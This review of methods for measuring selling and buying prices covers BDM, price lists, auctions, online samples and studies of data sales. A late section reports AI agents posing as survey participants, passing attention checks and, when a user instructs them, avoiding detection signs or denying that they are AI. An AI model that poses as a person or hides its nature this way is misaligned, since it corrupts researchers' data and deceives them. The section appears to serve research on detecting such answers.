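Researchers can measure someone's minimum selling price without asking them to name it. Suppose the owner of a travel mug would sell it for $7 or more, and the researcher is willing to pay up to $10. Under the BDM method, the owner should ask for $7. The table compares this with other formats, assuming the owner answers honestly.

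| Format | What the researcher learns | What the owner must understand | Sample size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDM question | The minimum is $7 | The drawn price, not the ask, is what a seller receives | Small |
| Price list in $2 steps | It is between $6 and $8 | One row will count, and the answers don't affect which | Slightly larger |
| Single offer of $8 | It is at most $8 | The offer is real and final | Several times larger |
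| Second-price selling auction | It is $7 | The second-lowest ask sets the price | Small, but people must take part in groups |
| BDM question reworded as choices | It is $7 | One choice will count, and the ask settles all of them | Small |

On the price list, the owner marks yes or no beside offers of $2, $4, $6, $8 and $10. The researcher then draws one row at random and carries out the owner's answer. An owner who values the item at $7 should refuse the first three offers and accept the other two. Refusing $8 as well would cost 20 cents on average, because the owner would miss a one-dollar gain a fifth of the time. Asking for $9 under the BDM method costs the same if all prices from $0 to $10 are equally likely. Mistakes therefore don't cost more on the list than under BDM, but the list lets the owner consider one price at a time.

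Asioli, Mignani and Alfnes (2021), in *Quick and easy?*, mention two weaknesses of price lists besides their coarse answers. Some people contradict themselves, for example by accepting $4 but refusing $6, and some drift toward the middle of the list regardless of what the good is worth to them.

The reworded BDM question changes the explanation but not the payment rule. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) recommends presenting the method as a list of choices between two options instead of as an auction. The mug's owner could imagine a separate question for every cent up to $10, such as "Would you rather keep the mug or take $3.41?" They answer all of the questions at once by naming the amount at which their answer changes from "keep" to "take". The researcher then draws one question at random and carries out the owner's choice.

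In *Strategyproofness*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas study a related kind of explanation, which first describes the options a person will have and then how their answer picks one. In the BDM method, if the draw is $8.20, the options are the mug and $8.20, and the owner's ask determines which one they get. A false ask can change the result only by picking the worse option. Their laboratory experiment with two simple procedures showed both promise and difficulties.

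Suppose that in the auction our owner asks for $7 and three others ask for $8.50, $9 and $11. Our owner sells for $8.50, and the researcher gets four asks for the price of one mug. But it is hard to get four people online at the same time, and they should not be able to see each other's asks. Dillon and Tomaselli (2025) sold business licences to firms and found that average bids were 61% lower in open auctions than in sealed ones. People who see other bids may learn something useful from them, but their answers are then no longer independent, which makes a treatment effect harder to measure.

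### What 1,000 single offers reveal

A single offer is the easiest format to understand because it works like a shop with a fixed price. Bishop and Heberlein used it when they mailed cheques to goose hunters. Its drawback is that each person reveals so little. Suppose a researcher makes one offer to each of 1,000 mug owners, with 200 people at each of five prices, and gets these invented results:

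| Offer | Owners who accept | Share with a minimum between this offer and the one below |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5% | 5% |
| $4 | 20% | 15% |
| $6 | 45% | 25% |
| $8 | 70% | 25% |
| $10 | 85% | 15% |

The acceptance rates trace a supply curve, which shows how many people would sell at each price. Half of the owners would sell at about $6.40, if minimums are spread evenly between $6 and $8. But the researcher doesn't know any individual's minimum. The owner from the example is one of 140 people who accepted $8, and would have given the same answer if the mug were worth 50 cents to them. The researcher therefore can't tell which owners have the highest minimums, or whether those owners would also pay the most to buy a mug.

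The acceptance rates are also imprecise. With 200 people per price, the 45% acceptance rate could easily be off by 7 percentage points. If all 1,000 owners had filled in a price list with the same five offers, the margin of error would be about 3 points. Matching that with single offers would take 5,000 people.

Whether single offers or BDM can detect a smaller treatment effect depends on how good the BDM answers are. Suppose minimums average $7 and all lie between $0 and $10, and the researcher makes each person one offer, with every amount in that range equally likely. Someone with a minimum of v then refuses with probability v/10, so the average minimum is $10 multiplied by the share who refuse. With 500 people in each group, the researcher could reliably detect an effect of about 80 cents. If everyone gave an honest ask under BDM instead, and asks typically varied by $2.50 around their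 average, the researcher could detect about 45 cents. Single offers would need more than three times as many people to detect an effect that small.

Real asks are rarely that accurate. Suppose confusion makes them vary by $3.50, and they also shift 40% of the way toward the middle of the price range, as the asks for cards roughly did. The BDM experiment could then reliably detect a true effect only if it were at least about $1.03. Single offers would be more sensitive, even though they reveal less about each person.

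Researchers can learn more from BDM draws by drawing most prices near each person's likely value. Arrieta-Ibarra and Ugander, in *A Personalized BDM Mechanism for Efficient Market Intervention Experiments*, predict that value from the person's characteristics and earlier participants' answers, then draw most prices from a range around the prediction. They keep the range hidden and reserve a small probability, such as 5%, for the two most extreme prices. If they predicted that our mug owner's minimum was between $5 and $9, asking for $8 would cost the owner about 12 cents on average, compared with 5 cents if prices were spread evenly from $0 to $10. Their method is for buyers, and it reduced the researchers' costs in a small trial on the online labour platform Amazon Mechanical Turk.

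### Do the formats give the same answers?

Asioli and colleagues compared the BDM method with a price list in a Norwegian laboratory, where 165 people tasted five snack bars and said what they would pay for them. The list ran from 6 to 30 kroner in nine steps. Everyone valued the bars twice, first by taste alone and then with information from the packaging.

| | BDM question | Price list |
|---|---|---|
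| Participants | 81 | 84 |
| Ease of understanding (1 to 7) | 5.59 | 5.95 |
| Ease of deciding on an answer (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 4.93 |
| Average time per bar | 12.2 seconds | 16.2 seconds |
| Average value of the sweet bar, by taste alone | 15.27 kroner | 17.21 kroner |

People found the list easier on both counts. The prices did not differ significantly overall, although the list gave slightly higher values in nine of ten comparisons. The experiment used the BDM method on one day and the list on the next, so other differences between the days could have affected the results. People valued the salty bars at only 7 to 9 kroner on average. Many must have valued them at less than the list's lowest price, and the researchers had to estimate those values with a statistical model.

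The list may have lost little real precision by recording an interval instead of a typed price. Two-thirds of the BDM bids ended in 0 or 5, more than three times the share expected if people considered every whole number.

*All Roads Lead to Rome?* found a larger difference between formats, with price lists producing lower buying prices than open questions. It also found that fewer people seemed willing to buy at a given price under the BDM method than when they had a real choice to buy at a fixed price.

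In *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay* (2012), Berry, Fischer and Guiteras had found the same pattern in 15 villages in northern Ghana. They sold ceramic water filters to people who cared for children, using either the BDM method or a single offer at a random price. Villagers watched a demonstration of both procedures and then had about two weeks to try a filter at a neighbour's home, talk to their families and find the money. The BDM answers still implied consistently lower values than the single offers.

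Berry and colleagues tested two explanations for the gap. The first was that people bid low to keep the filter's future price down, so the researchers told some bidders that their answers would help to set that price and others that it was fixed. The second was that people take a single offer as a sign of what the filter is worth, and so value it more. To test this, the researchers had some people draw the offer themselves, so that they could see it was random. Neither explanation accounted for the gap. The researchers suggest that people may bid cautiously because they dislike risk, losses or unknown odds.

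Despite the gap, Berry and colleagues conclude in a later version that the method gave sensible results in Ghana, even though many participants had little schooling. It also let them examine whether the people who valued a filter most benefited most, which single offers could not have shown. But similar caution among sellers might well raise their asking prices, so researchers should be wary of comparing a BDM price from one survey with a single-offer price from another.

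Auctions also seem to produce higher prices than BDM. According to Berry and colleagues, BDM bids were lower than second-price auction bids in all three experiments that had compared them. In one of these, *Revealing Consumers' Willingness-To-Pay*, Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2002) measured how far French consumers' bids were from their values and how widely the bids varied, and found that the auction did better, at least with the training they used. People who already shop in auctions may need little training. In *Vickrey vs. eBay*, Barrot, Albers and colleagues (2010) analysed 6,548 sealed bids for expensive goods on an auction website and concluded that regular online shoppers had little trouble with the second-price rule. All of these people were buyers, and few of them would have had as much practice at selling.

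### Simpler formats with similar errors

If people make mistakes because the BDM rule is hard to follow, a format with the same incentives but an easier rule should produce better answers. Brown, Liu and Tsoi, in *Is There a Better Way to Elicit Valuations than the BDM?*, tested this in a laboratory with sellers whose goods had induced values. The researchers compared an ordinary BDM question with three alternatives:

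- a clock, on which the price falls until the seller drops out
- a BDM question with extra help in working out what an ask would earn
- a price list that shows the prices one at a time, from high to low

The clock had the strongest theoretical case. Suppose a seller holds a card worth $7 to them and the clock counts down from $10. If the clock reaches the hidden drawn price while the seller is still in, the card sells at that price. At $9, the seller can drop out and keep the $7 card, or stay in until the clock reaches $7, which can't leave them with less. Dropping out at $7, the honest answer, is therefore obviously dominant, whereas answering honestly under the ordinary BDM rule is not.

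Like Li's results, an older auction experiment suggested that this would help. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) reports that bidders in 1987 quickly learned to bid honestly when the price rose step by step, but made large and lasting mistakes with sealed bids, which require people to think through each thing the others might do.

In Brown and colleagues' study, sellers' answers were no more accurate with the clock or the extra help than with the ordinary BDM question. The price list seemed to reduce misunderstanding of the rule, but it did not improve accuracy overall. These results contradict earlier online experiments as well as the theory.

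The price list result suggests that misreading the rule is only part of the problem. With prices up to $10, someone who expects to receive their own ask should ask $8.50 for the $7 card. If a clearer format corrects this mistake but the same person now picks $5.50 after drifting toward the middle of the list, the error is still $1.50. The clearer format could still help a researcher who needs only an average, because errors in both directions partly cancel out, while a shared misreading raises every ask.

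Price lists have looked much better elsewhere, though the comparison was not a fair one. Most students in the Zurich price-list experiment priced their card correctly, while few typed asks in the online BDM experiment were exactly right. The Zurich list had steps of one franc, so any seller of the 8.50-franc card who first accepted at 9 francs was counted as right, while a typed ask of $2.80 for a $3 card was counted as wrong. The Zurich students also had to work out their payoffs at every price. A fair comparison has to grade all formats by the same standard and assign people to them at random.

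In *Testing Willingness to Pay Elicitation Mechanisms in the Field*, Burchardi, De Quidt and colleagues tried variants of the BDM method on buyers in rural Uganda and found that it can also produce good answers. Easier wording takes little effort and is worth trying, but given Brown and colleagues' results, researchers should not assume that it has fixed the answers. They need to check accuracy with a good of known value, or find a way to measure the remaining errors.

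The clock also doesn't reveal the exact minimum of a seller whose card sells. If the drawn price is $9, the card sells when the clock reaches $9, and the researcher learns only that the seller's minimum is at most $9. If every price up to $10 is equally likely, 30% of honest sellers with a $7 card sell before the clock reaches their minimum. The researcher could let the clock run on and reveal the draw afterwards, but then an honest answer would no longer be obviously best, because a seller who drops out at $9 might already have sold for $10 without knowing it.

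### Using a second good to remove errors

Some people give high or low prices for almost everything, perhaps because they misunderstand the rule, like to bargain or are in a bad mood. Dizon-Ross and Jayachandran (2022), in *Improving Willingness-to-Pay Elicitation by Including a Benchmark Good*, propose measuring this tendency with a second, unrelated good and adjusting for it. In a survey experiment with selling prices, the researcher would estimate

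ask = a + τ × (read the text) + γ × (ask for the benchmark good)

Here, a is a constant, "read the text" is 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the other group, and τ is the treatment effect. γ is estimated from the data and describes how closely the two asks move together. If they are unrelated, γ is close to zero and the adjustment has almost no effect.

Dizon-Ross and Jayachandran tried the method with buying prices from 729 parents in Uganda. The parents priced seven goods for their children, such as a workbook and a ball, and two benchmark goods for adults, a pair of water containers and a poster of the country's parliament. Parents gave lower prices at weekends. Prices were also lower among parents who claimed many saintly traits, such as never being jealous. Psychologists use such claims as a sign that someone wants to look good. Both patterns probably had nothing to do with how much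 parents valued the children's goods.

| Difference in average price | Children's goods | Benchmark goods | Children's goods, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend instead of weekday | −13.9% | −17.0% | −2.4% |
| Claims every saintly trait instead of none | −22.5% | −35.0% | +1.4% |

Both patterns nearly disappeared after the adjustment. Nobody knows what caused the weekend effect. Parents interviewed at weekends had similar characteristics to those interviewed on weekdays, and the cash they had on hand did not explain it either. The benchmark good can therefore remove an error that researchers can't identify, as long as the error affects both goods.

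Randomization should spread weekends and bargainers about evenly across the groups in a survey experiment, so the main benefit of the adjustment is precision. In Uganda, it reduced the standard error of the weekend effect from 5.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Achieving the same reduction without the adjustment would have required about 2.6 times as many parents.

The adjustment can also remove differences that the researcher wants to keep. Richer people may pay more for both goods because they can afford to, and Dizon-Ross and Jayachandran warn that the adjustment could hide this real effect of income. They recommend benchmark goods that are cheap, so that demand depends little on income, and that appeal to people for different reasons than the main good does.

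What the adjustment removes also depends on when people price the benchmark good. If they price it before reading a text about data leaks, the adjustment removes only errors that were already there. If they price it afterwards, it can also remove an error that the text causes, such as distrust of the researcher that raises every asking price. But this works only if the text doesn't change what the benchmark good is worth to them, so a mug would be a reasonable choice but a subscription to another online service would not.

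A card with a fixed cash value can serve as a benchmark for sellers, because any difference between the ask and the card's value is an error. It would pick up misreadings of the rule, but not a reluctance to part with possessions, since nobody is attached to a card. The card's position in the price range also matters, because people in the card experiments tended to ask too much for cards worth less than the middle of the range and too little for those worth more. If the card is in the lower half and the main good in the upper half, the same person may ask too much for the card and too little for the good, and adjusting for the card error could then fail to correct the error for the good or make it worse.

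## What changes in online samples

The payment rule is the same online as in person, but the researcher can no longer see whether participants are paying attention, whether they believe the draw is real, or whether they have really given up what they sold. Lichtenstein and Slovic could spin a roulette wheel in front of their students, answer questions and run practice rounds until everyone seemed to understand. An online participant sees only a web page from a researcher they will never meet, and may be taking another survey at the same time.

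### Inattention and sample size

In *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021) spent about $1,650 on each of three groups: students in a laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh, participants from Prolific, and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Everyone played four short two-player games in which each player chose between two options. In two of the games, one option earned the player less and also lowered the total for both players, whatever the other player did. Neither selfish nor generous people have a reason to pick that option, so anyone who did was probably not paying attention.

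| | Laboratory | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 74 | 385 | 548 |
| Picked the bad option at least once | 10.8% | 12.2% | 36.9% |
| Estimated share of inattentive participants | 14% | 19% | 60% |
| Cost per participant | $22.08 | $4.36 | $3.01 |

The estimated shares are higher than the shares who picked a bad option because someone who chooses at random in both games has a one-in-four chance of avoiding the bad option both times. On MTurk, many people also seemed to pick whatever came first. When the bad option was listed first, 48% chose it at least once. All of these participants had passed a quiz about the instructions.

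Inattentive people dilute a treatment effect, because a text they have not read can't change their answers. If a share s of a sample answers at random, the difference between the groups shrinks to (1 − s) times its true size. To detect it as reliably as in a fully attentive sample of n people, the researcher needs about

n / (1 − s)²

Suppose asks have a standard deviation of $30 and a text lowers the asks of attentive people by $10. If everyone were attentive, about 140 people per group would be enough. With the shares in the table, the researcher would need about 190 per group in the laboratory, 215 on Prolific and 880 on MTurk. Gupta and colleagues calculate that a typical comparison of two games should cost $660 on Prolific, $1,830 on MTurk and $2,940 in the laboratory.

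A larger sample does not correct the average ask, though. If the true average is $40 and inattentive people drag a slider to random points between $0 and $100, averaging $50, the overall average would be about $42 on Prolific and $46 on MTurk.

Besides inattention, the groups differed in how they responded to temptation. The other two games tempted players to gain at their partner's expense, one more strongly than the other. The students cooperated less when the temptation was stronger, as in earlier research, while the online participants hardly reacted. After accounting for this weaker reaction, Gupta and colleagues found that the laboratory gave the best value for this comparison despite its price. But the students were certain to be paid for one of their decisions, while online participants had only a 10% chance, so the lower stakes may explain part of the difference. A follow-up on Prolific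 with a much stronger contrast between the games found an effect, but a smaller one than in comparable laboratory studies.

The bad results for MTurk do not apply to all of its workers. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025), people rated the quality of video clips. MTurk workers whom the researchers had vetted in an earlier study gave results about as reproducible as those of Prolific participants, although Prolific supplied many more suitable people. Rating a video is easier than working out a payment rule, so similar vetting might help less with a BDM question.

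### The dilemma of comprehension checks

Most online BDM studies test participants on the rule before they state a price. The researcher then has to decide what to do with those who get it wrong.

One option is to let participants retry the questions they get wrong. *BDM Variance Experiment*, the draft instructions for the planned experiment with cards worth $3, $6 and $9, contains a quiz with five true-or-false questions and six that ask for an amount. Participants who give a wrong answer see the correct one and are asked to try again. For example, they work out the bonus for someone who offers a $2 card for $1.70 when the random price is $2.50. Those who get it wrong are told that the bonus is $2.50 and then have to type that amount, so anyone can pass the quiz by copying. One of the true-or-false questions also reveals that an honest offer is best.

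The other option is to exclude people who give too many wrong answers. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used the buying version of the BDM method to measure what people on Prolific would pay to play computer games designed by other participants or an AI. Its first study excluded anyone who gave more than three wrong answers, which removed 9.7% of potential participants. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues, 2025) had 802 people in Britain trade lotteries through Prolific. About 75% answered every comprehension question correctly at the first attempt, and about 11% were excluded for answering incorrectly more than once.

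How strict such a rule is depends on the questions. If a quiz had five true-or-false questions and allowed three mistakes, 81% of people who guessed every answer would pass. Hardly anyone could pass by guessing if the questions asked for exact amounts. Even a strict quiz only shows that someone can apply the BDM procedure to an example. In Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues' experiment, the buyers who had passed the quiz still valued plainly described lotteries at about three times their average payout.

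Exclusion also changes whom the results describe, but the damage to the average ask has a limit when answers have one. Suppose 10% of participants fail, the others ask for $40 on average, and nobody can ask for less than $0 or more than $100. If everyone had stayed, the average would have been between

0.9 × $40 + 0.1 × $0 = $36

and

0.9 × $40 + 0.1 × $100 = $46

With 30% excluded, the range would run from $28 to $58, and the average of those who passed would say little about the rest.

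Researchers can avoid both problems by correcting wrong answers, letting everyone continue and recording who was right the first time. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRISM-X*, a study of bids for AI models. They showed participants the right answer and explained it, but did not make them repeat the question. The differences between the average bids for the models stayed the same after adjusting for each person's score. But this adjustment could hardly have changed them, because every participant bid for all of the models and had the same score for each. A better check is to calculate the differences separately for people who passed and people who failed. In a survey experiment, researchers can similarly report the treatment effect for everyone and again for those who were right the first time, provided everyone took the quiz before reading the treatment text.

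### Believing in the draw and the payment

Online participants have to trust that the price is random and that the money will arrive. Conlon and Schwardmann showed the random price as a spinner coming to rest on an amount between $0 and $1. This makes the draw easy to follow, but the researcher's software controls where the spinner stops. Gupta and colleagues told online participants that the numbers of a public state lottery would determine who was paid. The lottery was drawn that evening, after everyone had made their decisions. Anyone could look up the numbers, and the researchers could not control them or know them in advance. The same procedure would work for a BDM price, but sellers would have to wait until the evening to find out whether they had sold.

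Doubts about payment raise asks even among people who understand the rule perfectly. Let v be what the good is worth to a seller who has to give it up before receiving any money, and let r be the probability with which they expect the money to arrive. A sale at price p is worth rp on average, so a risk-neutral seller should accept only prices of at least

v / r

Someone who would give up an account for $40, but thinks there is a one in five chance that the researcher won't pay, should ask for $50. If reading a text about data leaks lowers this person's trust from 90% to 80%, the price they should ask for rises from about $44 to $50, even though the account is worth as much to them as before. The researcher can limit this effect by paying through the platform and naming a payment date, and can check for it by asking both groups at the end how confident they were that the money would come.

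### Delivering the good or proving that it is gone

In an online study, a buyer has to receive a good, and a seller has to own one and then give it up. Digital goods are easy to deliver to buyers. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants stated what they would pay to play an improved game instead of a basic one, and then had to play one of the two for at least a minute. The researchers deducted the price from the participant's bonus. Participants received other purchases, such as a personal link to a game, both at the end of the study and in a message on Prolific.

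*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) also kept the whole transaction inside one session. Its 610 participants, from CloudResearch Connect, could let an AI choose products for them. The AI's selection earned them 15 coins more than a standard selection, at 50 coins to the dollar, but their data might leak to a seller, who would then raise a later price by 30 coins. Participants then bid for a label that would rule out leaks in a second round that followed immediately. In money terms, the label was worth at most 15 coins, because anyone worried about a leak could take the standard selection and give up only that amount.

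People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average and the others bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues interpret the high bids as a strong demand for certainty about privacy, but random answering is hard to rule out as another explanation. Bids could range from 0 to 30 coins, so random bids would have averaged 15, which was also the best bid for many participants. Bidding 17.7 instead of 15 cost only about a quarter of a cent on average. Random answers don't explain why the AI's users bid more than the others, but the level of the bids would be easier to interpret if the predicted bid had not been in the middle of the scale.

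Selling is harder to arrange online. In a laboratory, the seller holds the item, such as a mug, while deciding on a price. Online, the researcher must either post mugs to everyone in advance or ask people to sell a mug they have only been promised, which they may be less reluctant to lose. It is cheaper to buy something participants already have, such as access to an account, but the researcher then needs proof that they had it. If prices are drawn evenly from $0 to $100, someone who never uses the account can ask for $0, be certain to sell, and receive $50 on average for giving up nothing.

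The researcher also needs proof that sellers have stayed off their accounts as agreed. A seller who expects to log in secretly every fourth day gives up only about three quarters of the account's value, and so might ask for $30 instead of $40. Participants must know about the checks before they state a price, and the checks must be good enough for participants to expect them to work. Checks announced only afterwards can prevent cheating but can't correct the prices participants have already stated.

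Some participants will leave before their sale is complete. The researcher should still count their asks. People who ask for less are more likely to sell, so dropping sellers who quit tends to raise the average ask. Suppose 60 of 100 participants sell after asking for $30 on average, and the other 40 asked for $55 on average, so the overall average is $40. If a fifth of the sellers quit and the researcher drops them, the average rises to about $41.40.

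People who leave before stating an ask are a bigger problem because they provide no ask to analyze. Fewer than half of those who opened the card survey with 2,575 participants finished it. Dropout need not bias a comparison if it happens before the survey assigns people to groups. But if a text about data leaks drives away the people who worry most about privacy, those who remain will be unusually unconcerned about it, and their asks will understate the text's effect. Researchers should therefore assign the treatment as late as possible and report how many people left each group after assignment.

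### BDM wording without a sale

Real transactions are a lot of trouble, so some researchers explain the BDM rule but don't carry out any trades. Two recent studies of AI models did this when measuring buying prices.

Kirk and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four AI models and then bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each. Before the conversations, participants read that the researchers would pick one model at random and give them access at cost price if their bid was high enough. They also read that it was in their best interest to state their true maximum. They learned only at the debriefing that no subscriptions were available, because of "technical and ethical constraints". The average bid was $2.96, and 18.2% of bids were zero. Participants bid 43 cents more for a model trained on their own earlier ratings than for a generic one.

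The main text of *PRISM-X* calls these bids hypothetical, but participants would not have understood them that way. In most research on hypothetical bias, unpaid respondents know that their answers have no consequences. Here, participants who believed the instructions had the same reason to bid honestly as in a real sale, while those who doubted them were answering a hypothetical question, so the bids are a mixture of the two. The comparison between models is easier to defend than the $2.96 figure, because the bids ranked the models in the same order as the participants' ratings did. The bid and the rating favoured the same model 72% of the time.

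False promises of a sale can also harm later studies. Many people on these platforms take part in study after study, and those who learn at a debriefing that a sale was never possible have a reason to doubt the next researcher who promises one. Gupta and colleagues list the expectation of being deceived among the known problems with MTurk. If a sale is impossible, it is better to say so before the price question and treat the answers as hypothetical.

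Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, asked 117 people on Prolific to judge texts from four unnamed AI models and then bid for access to their favourite. The task description included a $15 allowance and a random price between $0 and $15. Karim explained the rule beforehand but made no payments and gave no one access, and therefore calls the bids "hypothetical or weakly incentivized valuations".

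The main result was a statistically insignificant link between how beautiful people considered a text and how much they would pay for it. Each extra point on a seven-point beauty scale went with an extra 52 cents, but with so few participants, the result is compatible with anything from 76 cents less to $1.79 more per point, so it does not rule out a substantial premium. Karim suggests treating the estimate as a lower bound because weak incentives may have hidden an effect. However, weak incentives can also exaggerate an effect, as when people overstate what they would pay for things they have just praised.

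The spread of the bids is another reason for caution. The bids averaged $6.70 with a standard deviation of $4.21, close to the $7.50 and $4.33 expected from numbers picked uniformly at random between $0 and $15. Real differences in taste and income could produce the same pattern, so these figures can't distinguish considered bids from careless ones. Having participants price a card of known value under the same rule could have done so.

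### Answers written by AI

Some online participants now let AI write their answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people in each version. They recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs, and flagged participants who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer. They flagged fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on MTurk. They could not confirm individual cases, or distinguish people who had AI write the whole answer from people who only had it correct their grammar. Most of the earlier estimates they review are between 20% and 46%, depending on the platform, the task and the method of measurement.

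Participants in a scientific survey gain nothing from the results, so those who care only about the fee do best to finish quickly. A BDM sale makes false accounts more tempting, because someone who runs several could "sell" things that the invented participants never owned, as well as collect a fee for each account.

Common safeguards against bots and AI use are weaker than they look. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) describes an online game that relied on a comprehension test and disabled copying and pasting to keep out bots. But Xu and Malkin point out that AI models can pass ordinary attention and comprehension checks, arguably better than people can. When they disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, the data got worse. On Prolific, they flagged nobody after politely asking participants not to use AI, but they had found at most four cases without the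 request, so the drop could be due to chance.

In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) mixed AI-generated answers to three real surveys with human ones. Existing text detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance when an AI agent answered the whole survey as one consistent invented person. Combining several signs of unusual behaviour improved detection considerably, though a user who knew about a particular sign could instruct the agent to avoid it.

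Tests that don't rely on text may hold up better. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a comparison in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, while AI agents passed in 17% of 240 attempts. That gap could close as agents get better at understanding video. Xu and Malkin found no autonomous browser agents among their participants, but they collected their data before such agents were widely available. In their own trials, agents often said they were AI when asked, and some refused to fill in surveys meant for people. It is therefore worth asking participants whether they are AI, even though a user can tell an agent to deny it.

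BDM questions are especially exposed to AI-generated answers because a single number gives a text detector nothing to examine. Asking participants to price a card of known value doesn't help either, since an AI that applies the BDM rule will ask exactly $2 for a $2 card. But it has no account of its own to give up for a month, so its price for doing so is invented. Such answers may also distort results more than random ones, because many answers from one model could cluster around the same amount, moving the average ask and making it look more precise than it is. Requiring proof that participants own what they are selling would stop false accounts, but not real owners who use an AI to set their price.

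## Selling personal data and time off social media

Buying personal data in a laboratory avoids some problems of online samples, because the researcher meets the sellers. In *The willingness to sell personal data* (2018), Volker Benndorf and Hans-Theo Normann bought contact details and Facebook data from students, using the BDM method in some sales and single offers in others. About one in six participants refused to sell. The others asked for an average of 15 euros for their contact details and 19 euros for their Facebook data.

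These averages leave out the people who care most about their data. If the researchers had counted each refusal as an ask of 100 euros, the average would have risen from 19 euros to 32.50, and at 1,000 euros per refusal it would have risen to 182.50. Neither number is more correct, so an average for everybody has no clear meaning. The median is safer here, as it is for asks above the price range. Researchers cannot identify refusals from single offers, since somebody who would never sell and somebody with a minimum of 6 euros both turn down 5 euros.

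### A marketplace for X data

Users of X, formerly Twitter, can download an archive of their account data. Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025), in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, asked Americans on Prolific whether they would sell this archive and for how much. They ran two experiments with 1,250 people each.

In the first experiment, a control group decided whether to donate the data to researchers for free. Two groups could sell it to a single research team, which would offer a random price between $0.25 and $1 in one group and between $1 and $1.75 in the other. Two other groups read about a marketplace with the same price ranges, where at least 25 researchers would each pay for a copy. All five groups read that a tool would first remove sensitive data, such as private messages. In the second experiment, every sale was on the marketplace at $0.25 to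 $1. The buyers were either university researchers or small and medium-sized companies, and only some participants read about the tool.

Offering money raised the percentage of people willing to share their data by 12 to 25 points compared with asking for a donation. The marketplace raised it by 6.8 points compared with a single buyer. The higher price range did not make people more willing, and neither the range nor the marketplace significantly affected the prices people asked. The percentage willing to sell was 5.5 points higher when the buyers were researchers rather than companies, but this difference was not significant. The privacy tool had no significant effect.

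Alizadeh and Gilardi also report that about 64% of participants set a price within the suggested range, and contrast this with the $5 to $10 that earlier studies had offered for such data. But only participants who had already said they were willing to sell, about two-thirds of the sample, named a price. If the 64% refers to this group, only about 43% of the whole sample set a price within the suggested range.

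### The instructions line by line

Alizadeh and Gilardi used the BDM method to avoid hypothetical bias. Whether it could do so depends on what participants read.

| What participants read | What they could conclude |
|---|---|
| Some of the information "may not reflect reality" | The sale may be imaginary |
| The computer has already generated an offer | A high ask can't raise the offer |
| If the offer is above their ask, they will get "the offered amount" | An honest ask is best |
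| Example with one buyer: the offer is $0.80, the seller asks for $0.60 and gets $0.60 | A higher ask brings in more money |
| Example with a marketplace: the seller asks for $0.60, 30 buyers match it, and the seller gets $18 | The ask is multiplied by the number of buyers |
| After the survey: there is no marketplace, and nobody has to send any data | The answers had no consequences |

The third line is the BDM rule, but in the examples the seller receives the ask instead of the offer. Somebody who learns better from examples than from rules would therefore misread the procedure as first-price.

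Suppose a participant would sell the archive for as little as $0.40, and every offer between $0.25 and $1 is equally likely. If the participant is paid the offered price, the best ask is $0.40. If the participant is paid the asking price, the best ask is $0.70, halfway between $0.40 and the highest offer.

| What the participant believes | Best ask | Chance of a sale | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
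| Sellers receive the drawn offer | $0.40 | 80% | 24 cents |
| Sellers receive their own ask | $0.70 | 40% | 12 cents |
| Nobody will buy the data | Any amount | None | Nothing |

Most asks fell within the suggested range, but that range includes both $0.40 and $0.70, so we can't tell from this finding which rule participants had in mind. It is also weak evidence of what the data are worth to them, since people's asks tend to move toward whatever range they are shown.

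The price ranges could have revealed the misreading. With offers between $1 and $1.75, the same participant should still ask for $0.40 under the BDM rule, but for about $1.08 if sellers receive their own ask. Participants who misread the rule should therefore ask for about 38 cents more in the group with the higher range. Alizadeh and Gilardi found no significant difference, but their test was very unlikely to detect one this small. In the full regression for the first experiment, the standard error for the difference between women's and men's asks is about 98. If the unit is dollars, as in the questionnaire, a few participants must have typed enormous amounts. Comparing medians would have been much more informative.

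The warning in the consent form is a smaller problem than the examples, because participants who only half believed in the sale still had a reason to be honest, though a weaker one. The warning was also fair to participants, because they then read false claims, for instance that the marketplace had opened two weeks earlier and already had offers from buyers.

Participants also answered two questions about the instructions, one on whether they could sell to more than one researcher and one on whether they could sell only part of their data. Neither question covered what a seller would be paid. In the first experiment, 11% of participants got at least one wrong, as did 8% in the second. Alizadeh and Gilardi kept these people in the sample, as they had announced in advance. They also kept 24 people in the first experiment and 34 in the second who said they had no social media account, although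 everyone had to confirm at the start that they had an active account on X.

A mistake like the one in the examples is easy to miss because most of the text is correct. Before a survey starts, a researcher can check each example by working out what the seller would have earned with a slightly higher asking price. In the example with one buyer, the seller who asked for $0.60 would have earned ten cents more by asking for $0.70, but under the BDM rule that change should not have affected the seller's earnings.

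### One buyer or twenty-five

On the marketplace, sellers asked for a price per buyer. A seller who asked for $0.40 and found 25 buyers would receive $10, as much as the highest of the earlier one-off offers. With the same number of buyers, the lowest suggested price of $0.25 would bring in $6.25, and $1 would bring in $25. Alizadeh and Gilardi point out that the marketplace would have made data cheaper for each buyer, but sellers would not necessarily have accepted less money in total.

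It takes effort to download the archive and run it through the tool, but sellers have to do this only once. Let h be what this effort costs the seller, d how much they mind each additional person having the data, and n the number of buyers. The lowest price per buyer they should accept is

h/n + d

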